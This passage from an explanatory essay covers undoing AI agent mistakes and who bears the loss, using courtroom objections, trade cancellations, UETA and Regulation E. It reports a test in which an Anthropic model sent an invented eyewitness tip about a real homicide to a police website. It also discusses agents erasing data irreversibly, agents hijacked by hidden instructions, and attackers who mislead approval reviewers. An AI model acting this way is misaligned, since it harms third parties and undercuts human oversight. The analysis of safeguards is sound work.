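Delaying permanent deletion can prevent more loss than having a reviewer. In the earlier $500,000 example, the expected loss was $500, and a reviewer who caught 13.6% of harmful actions saved $68 of that. A thirty-day staged deletion of a folder that people open once a month would save about $316, if whoever finds it missing reports it and restoring it costs nothing. With both protections, the expected loss falls to about $159, provided the delay works equally well for the deletions the reviewer misses.

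The agent must not be able to end the delay. An agent trying to free up disk space has a reason to empty the trash, since hidden files still take up room. The permission to erase data permanently should therefore belong to a different account. The delay also uses storage and can conflict with a duty to erase data. If a customer has asked the company to delete their personal data, a hidden copy kept for ninety days could still leak.

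### Canceling a mistaken trade

American stock exchanges have a procedure for late objections. It took its modern form after the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. That afternoon, the exchanges decided to cancel trades made at prices at least 60% away from the price just before the crash. Nobody who traded during those minutes could have known which trades would stand.

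The rules that followed set the limits in advance. A firm generally had 30 minutes after a trade to ask the exchange to review it as "clearly erroneous." During normal hours, the trade price had to differ from a reference price, usually the last sale, by at least 10% for shares priced up to $25, 5% for those up to $50, and 3% for more expensive ones. If one event affected more than twenty stocks, the threshold rose to 30%.

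These limits protect the other party to a trade, who may have resold the shares or made other decisions based on it. They also mean that an expensive mistake can stand if each trade was close enough to the market price. When Knight Capital's router malfunctioned in 2012, the New York Stock Exchange canceled trades in only six of the more than one hundred stocks the router had traded and left the rest in place.

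Exchanges have since come to rely more on prevention, which avoids disputes over whether to cancel a trade. In 2013 they began introducing price bands, which block trades too far from recent prices. Amendments that took effect in 2022 ended the review of most trades made while the bands apply.

The older procedure is still a useful model for agents that deal with other companies. A company could agree with its furniture supplier that either side has 24 hours to cancel any order more than three times the usual size. If the company's agent ordered 1,000 chairs instead of the usual 100, the manager would have until the next day to cancel, and the supplier would know not to load the truck before then. The two companies have to agree in advance, because a supplier that has already delivered 1,000 chairs has little reason to take them back.

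### The lost season of *The Challenge Sverige*

On October 14, 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the edited second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, less than six weeks before its premiere. The newspaper's unnamed sources alleged that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026) reported that Aftonbladet put the loss at hundreds of days of work and that the AI claim was in dispute.

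The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that a person had deleted the season by mistake and that no AI was involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The claim that an agent deleted it rests on unnamed sources, so the incident should not count as evidence about agents. The story still spread faster than the correction. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* included TV4's finding, but its headline still blamed an agent.

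The incident is still a good example of a failed recovery. TV4's program director, Mia Lindqvist, blamed a failed backup. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the season again, but TV4 had no usable copy of their earlier work and had to move the premiere from November 22 into 2027. Anyone who backs up an agent's inputs should check whether the results are saved too, especially if they took months to produce.

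### A false tip to the police

An agent did make the next mistake, and nobody noticed it for more than two months. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having the model make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the model submitted an invented eyewitness account of a real homicide through the site's form.

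Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown, and told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Anthropic took 72 days to discover the submission and nine more to report it, a total of 81 days.

The tip did little damage, mostly by luck. The police found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). If it had reached a detective, an innocent person could have come under suspicion, or the victim's family could have had false hope. A correction 81 days later might have ended the inquiry but would not have given back the detective's time or undone what the family had gone through.

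Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action it found. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, notified each government agency involved, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The suspension was sensible, because a test of whether a model can fill in a form works just as well on a copy of the page that records the submission without sending it to anyone.

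A trial lawyer hears an improper answer when the jury does and can move to strike it within seconds. In Philadelphia, neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its logs. A company whose agents contact outsiders therefore needs to look for mistakes. The agent's software could keep a separate list of everything it sends or submits, and a person could read that list every day. Nearly nine-tenths of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip, so earlier detection would have helped far more than a faster report.

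### Beliefs and records

A struck answer does its harm through what the jurors believe, so the harm can be partly repaired. An instruction that removes half of the answer's influence may change the verdict. But if no readable copy of a deleted record exists, no explanation or apology can bring back any part of it. People can sometimes build a substitute, as TV4's editors did from the raw footage and PocketOS's customers did from emails and calendars, but the substitute takes new work and may contain new mistakes. For deletions, designers should therefore focus on making copies and adding delays before the agent acts.

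False and confidential messages are closer to an answer struck from the record, because they also affect what people believe. But a judge can correct the mistake within a minute, in front of everyone who heard it, and jurors have a duty to obey the instruction to disregard it. A mistaken email is harder for a company to correct, because the customer may have forwarded it to people the company can't identify and has no duty to forget it.

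A judge can't make jurors forget a witness's answer, and replacing them means a new trial. But if an AI agent reads something it shouldn't, such as a colleague's medical record or an attacker's hidden instructions, the user can close the session and restart from a point saved before the agent read it. Restarting is more reliable than telling the agent to ignore what it read, and usually loses only a few minutes of work. The user first has to check whether the agent has copied the material into its memory file or sent it to anyone.

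## Who bears the loss when nobody objected

In court, when damage can't be repaired, the party whose lawyer did not object in time usually bears the loss. Max Roach owed about $8,000 largely because his lawyer objected to the hearsay a day late. If an AI agent erases a company's contracts after the office manager approved the deletion or let a veto window run out, the company will want to know whether it can still recover the loss from the agent's vendor.

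### When a court corrects an error nobody objected to

The courtroom rule has a safety valve, the plain error test. In *Puckett*, the U.S. Supreme Court listed four conditions that a defendant in a federal criminal case must meet:

1. There was an error, and the defendant did not deliberately give up the right to complain of it.
2. The error is clear or obvious, so that nobody could reasonably dispute it.
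3. The error affected the defendant's substantial rights, which ordinarily means that it changed the outcome.
4. The error seriously affects the fairness, integrity or public reputation of judicial proceedings.

Meeting all four is difficult, "as it should be," the Court added, quoting an earlier decision.

Puckett met the first two conditions because the government admitted that it had broken its promise to support a lower sentence. He failed the third because he would probably have received the same sentence even if the prosecutor had kept the promise. The trial judge had said that defendants who went on committing crimes almost never got the reduction. Scalia thought the fourth was a problem too. Puckett had helped with a fraud while awaiting sentence, and rewarding him for accepting responsibility would have been "so ludicrous" that it would itself have damaged the courts' reputation.

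Justice David Souter, dissenting, argued that the harm was the conviction itself, whatever the length of the sentence. Puckett had given up his right to a trial in return for a promise that the government then broke. Scalia replied that this reasoning would make the third condition meaningless, because any error in a case that ended in conviction would then meet it.

An earlier case, *Santobello v. New York* (1971), shows the value of a prompt objection. The prosecution had promised to recommend no sentence, but a prosecutor who apparently didn't know this asked for the one-year maximum. The defense lawyer objected at once. The judge imposed the year anyway and said that the request had not influenced him. The Supreme Court still threw out the judgment, and Santobello did not have to show that he would otherwise have received a shorter sentence. Puckett did have to show this, because his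 lawyer never mentioned the agreement.

A convicted defendant can also claim that the lawyer's silence was incompetent. Under *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), the defendant must show that the lawyer's work fell below an objective standard of reasonableness, and that there is a reasonable probability that the result would have been different without the mistake. Courts presume that a lawyer had sensible reasons, so keeping quiet to avoid drawing attention to a witness's answer rarely counts as incompetence. Parties to civil cases generally have no such claim, so Roach could only have sued his lawyer.

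### Whether approval should end the user's claim

Suppose the vendor's terms make the user responsible for every action the user approves or fails to stop. There is a reasonable case for this. The office manager set the task, knows which files matter, and was the last person who could have saved them. The vendor can't know that the company still needs contracts from 2009. If the vendor paid for every approved mistake, the manager would have less reason to read the requests, and careful customers would pay higher prices to cover the mistakes of careless ones.

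The case against making the user bear the loss starts with how people behave at these prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of the paid testers approved a dangerous command. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. Such a person protects the technology and its maker at their own expense, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. An approval button is an easy way to create a moral crumple zone. The vendor adds a prompt, the user clicks "approve" as most people would, and the vendor then has a log showing that the user consented.

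The reasons for the courtroom rule partly support both arguments. It exists mainly to get problems raised while they are still easy to fix, which favors requiring the manager to speak up. But courts require an objection only once the ground for it is apparent. The lawyer in *Archibald* did not have to object to a question that looked harmless, and by the same reasoning a manager who approved "run cleanup script" has not missed a chance to object to the loss of the contracts.

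One argument against making the vendor cover every loss is that a customer could then sandbag by letting a doubtful action go ahead and claiming for it later.

The crumple-zone argument also has limits. If a records manager reads that a folder holds 412 files and has no backup, and then approves its deletion, the manager had real control. Courts often make clients bear the consequences of their lawyers' inattention. But the client chose the lawyer, the lawyer is trained, and the client can sue the lawyer.

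Unlike anyone in a courtroom, the vendor also designs the conditions in which the other side has to object. Hossain and colleagues' fullest approval screen cut approvals of unsafe requests from 55.0% to 24.2%. If each unsafe action costs $10,000, switching to such a screen prevents an average of $3,080 in losses per unsafe request. A vendor that bears none of the loss gains nothing from the switch except keeping customers who might otherwise leave. A vendor that bears half saves $1,540, and the user, who bears the rest, still has a reason to read the screen.

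A fair contract would therefore distinguish between kinds of approval and silence. The following division is a proposal, not existing law.

| What happened | Nearest courtroom equivalent | Who should bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The manager approved a request that stated the target, the effect and the lack of a backup | A lawyer who says "no objection" | The manager's company |
| The manager approved a vague or misleading request | A harmless question that brings out an improper answer | Mostly the vendor |
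| The manager saw a clear notice and let the veto window run out | A lawyer who forfeits an objection | The manager's company, unless the agent's mistake was obvious and serious |
| The notice never arrived, or left no time to respond | A witness who answers before the lawyer can speak | The vendor |
| The agent did something other than what the manager approved | An answer to a question nobody asked | The vendor |

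The exception in the third row works like the plain error test. If the manager told the agent to archive old invoices and it erased the customer database instead, the vendor should bear the loss even if the manager missed a ten-minute notice. If the agent deleted a folder that the instructions arguably covered, the manager's company should bear the loss.

### Errors made with somebody else's agent

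The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 makes a person's right to undo a mistake depend on whether they had a chance to catch it. Every US state except New York has adopted the act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It covers "electronic agents," meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step.

Suppose a customer wants 10 chairs but types 100 on a furniture seller's website, which accepts the order at once. Under section 10, the customer can undo the order if the site gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The customer must promptly tell the seller after discovering the mistake and take reasonable steps to return the chairs. The customer must not have used them or benefited from them. The seller can't remove this right by contract.

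According to the official comment, the rule gives sellers a reason to build in safeguards, such as a screen that repeats the order and asks the customer to confirm it. A customer who clicks through that screen without reading it loses this right to undo the order, but may still be able to rely on the contract or on the general law of mistake.

The right covers only an individual's own error in dealing with another person's electronic agent. If the customer correctly asked their own AI agent for 10 chairs and the agent ordered 100, the customer made no error on the seller's site. The customer also cannot avoid the contract just because no human saw the order, since section 14 allows two electronic agents to form a contract without human review.

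Another part of section 10 may help with an agent's errors. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors in their messages and only one follows it, that party can undo an error that the other would have detected by following it too. The comment extends this to errors made by machines. A company and its furniture supplier could therefore agree that both will check by telephone any order more than three times the usual size. If the company did its part and the supplier shipped 1,000 chairs without checking, the company would have a good argument for returning them.

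### Bank transfers and Regulation E

Regulation E, which protects American consumers who make electronic payments from their bank accounts, is more lenient about silence than the courts are. It covers accounts held mainly for personal or household purposes, so it would not protect the office manager's company.

The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits a bank customer's liability according to how quickly the customer reports a problem. A customer who reports a stolen card within two business days of learning of the theft owes at most $50. After that the limit is generally $500. The customer also has 60 days from the date the bank sends a statement to report any unauthorized transfer on it. A customer who misses that deadline can owe the full amount of later transfers, but only if the bank proves that a timely report would have prevented them.

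The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, gives an example in its *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*. A thief steals a card on Monday, and the customer learns of it that day but doesn't tell the bank until Friday. The deadline for timely notice was the end of Wednesday.

| Thief takes on Tuesday | Thief takes on Thursday | Customer owes |
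|---|---|---|
| $100 | $600 | $500 |
| $600 | $100 | $150 |

The thief takes $700 in both cases. In the second, the customer owes $50 of Tuesday's $600 and all of Thursday's $100, because only Thursday's transfer came after the deadline. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Compliance Outlook*, gives an example with a longer delay. The customer already owes $500 for transfers in January and ignores the statement that lists them. More than 60 days after the bank sent that statement, the thief takes another $400, and the customer owes $900 in total.

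Under Regulation E, a customer who stays silent bears roughly the losses that the silence caused. Carelessness before the theft, even writing the PIN on the card, doesn't increase the customer's share, and the bank must extend the deadlines for someone who was in the hospital or on a long trip. A trial lawyer who objects late, by contrast, can lose the objection entirely. Regulation E is the better model for an agent that makes a series of payments. A user who ignored a warning for a week would bear the cost of the payments that a prompt reply would have stopped, and the vendor would remain responsible for the earlier ones.

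These limits apply only to unauthorized transfers, however. CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* excludes transfers by a person to whom the customer gave the card or access code, unless the customer has told the bank that this person is no longer authorized. If a customer lends her brother a debit card to buy $50 worth of groceries and he spends $900, she is liable for all of it. Even if she tells him to stop using the card, she remains liable for his transfers until she notifies the bank.

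### Whether an AI agent counts as a trusted person

Many customers give a payment agent a card number or login, much like the customer who lends a card to a brother. It is unclear whether the same exception applies, because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, and an AI agent is neither.

That gap may not help the customer. If the agent is just a tool, the customer arguably made and authorized the transfer by using it. If the "person" is the company that runs the agent, the exception applies because the customer gave that company the login. The customer has a better argument if an attacker hijacks the agent with hidden instructions, because the attacker is a person who never had authority.

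*Agentic AI Payments* (2026), by the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for American retail banks, treats the question of who pays as open. It reported in January that federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on payment agents. In November, the payments company Chargeflow (2026) found no CFPB rule or guidance on how Regulation E applies to these agents. Chargeflow also reported that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents but warned companies against using agents to avoid blame. His remarks are not a rule and do not settle who pays.

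Banks have the opposite worry. Regulation E also requires them to deal with "incorrect" transfers, and Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026), a law firm's note, warns that banks may unwittingly end up covering losses from agents' mistakes. It is also uncertain whether a transfer is incorrect when the bank did exactly what the agent asked.

Credit cards raise a similar problem. A separate regulation normally limits a customer's liability for unauthorized use to $50, but the limit doesn't apply if whoever used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority." The Consumer Bankers Association considers it unclear, at best, whether giving an agent permission to shop creates that authority. The card networks voluntarily offer more protection than the law requires, but an agent looking for the cheapest way to pay might choose a newer payment system that lacks this extra protection.

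### What banks and vendors put in their contracts

Some banks have assigned responsibility without waiting for regulators. In November, PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reported that Wells Fargo was telling customers they are responsible for what their AI agents do with their money. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), a post on an innovation blog, attributes similar positions to Citi, PNC and Citizens. Other banks would rather avoid the question of who is responsible. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that major banks are moving to keep agents out of customers' accounts. It also reports that financial services lawyers say the growing use of agents could test consumer protection laws and lead to litigation.

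These terms may achieve less than they appear to. Under the CFPB's comment, no agreement can make a customer liable for more of an unauthorized transfer than Regulation E allows. If an agent's transfer instead falls under the exception for trusted people, the customer is liable even without the bank's terms. The terms still matter in practice, because a customer who reads "you are responsible" may never file a claim.

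*California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in December that the state is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers. In August, the National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, had urged members of Congress to watch how consumer protection law applies to AI agents.

Authorization will be hard to prove under any rule. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. If the shopper set a $100 limit in a chat with the agent, the proof is probably in the records of the agent's vendor. Under Regulation E, the bank has to prove that a transfer was authorized. A contract could put a similar burden on the vendor, which controls the prompt and usually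 keeps the log.

A customer could also sue the vendor to recover the loss. Participants in a Consumer Bankers Association symposium thought a product liability claim over a defective agent was possible. They doubted that many consumers would bring one over a small loss, because of the cost and because most online services require arbitration and rule out class actions. Agency law is a less certain route. It requires a human agent, such as a real estate agent, to be loyal and careful toward the client, but it assumes the agent can agree to those duties. A business that spends heavily on agents has more bargaining power than a shopper and can negotiate terms like those in the table above before anything goes wrong.

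### What the rules on human oversight require

Rules on human oversight cover whether a person must be able to stop an agent, and mostly leave who pays for a loss to other law. Some call for a stop before an irreversible action, while others call only for a person to be able to intervene.

| Text | Who it covers | What it asks for | A stop before irreversible actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | People must be able to oversee the system, override its output and interrupt it | No general requirement |
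| Singapore's framework for agentic AI (2026) | Organizations that use agents, voluntarily | Human approval at defined checkpoints | Yes, as a recommendation |
| Singapore Consensus (2026), human oversight principle | Developers and users of agents, voluntarily | Human decisions at defined points, matched to the risk and reversibility of the action | It is one of several options |

Of the three, only Article 14 is binding law, and it applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. It would not normally cover an agent that tidies an office server. The closest it comes to an approval gate is a rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, nobody may act on such an identification until two qualified people have separately confirmed it.

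Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. A company therefore has to check the current version of the Act for the date that applies to it.

Singapore's framework comes closest to requiring a gate. In the companion report to the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list the framework's four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior by the agent, and limits the user has set. A request to erase the contracts would meet the second trigger, however routine it looked.

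The Consensus itself is more flexible. Bengio and colleagues consider it impossible for people to approve every action in a long task. They accept approval checkpoints, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight, and would relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. That is sensible for routine work, but a batch review at the end of the day can't save a folder that the agent erased in the morning. A good record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. An agent that has made 1,000 deletions without an error could still make a ruinous error about once in every 1,000 deletions.

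Several companies already build in stops that Article 14 would not require. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. On AWS, an agent can hand control back to a person, who may change the details of an action before it runs. A manager who corrects a folder name at that point has almost certainly read the request, so a record of the correction is better evidence of a real decision than a click on "approve."

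A recorded click could also result from an attack. Bengio and colleagues cite Google DeepMind work on attackers who might wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. A contract that treats every recorded approval as final would make the deceived user bear the loss, even if the vendor could have displayed the real action.
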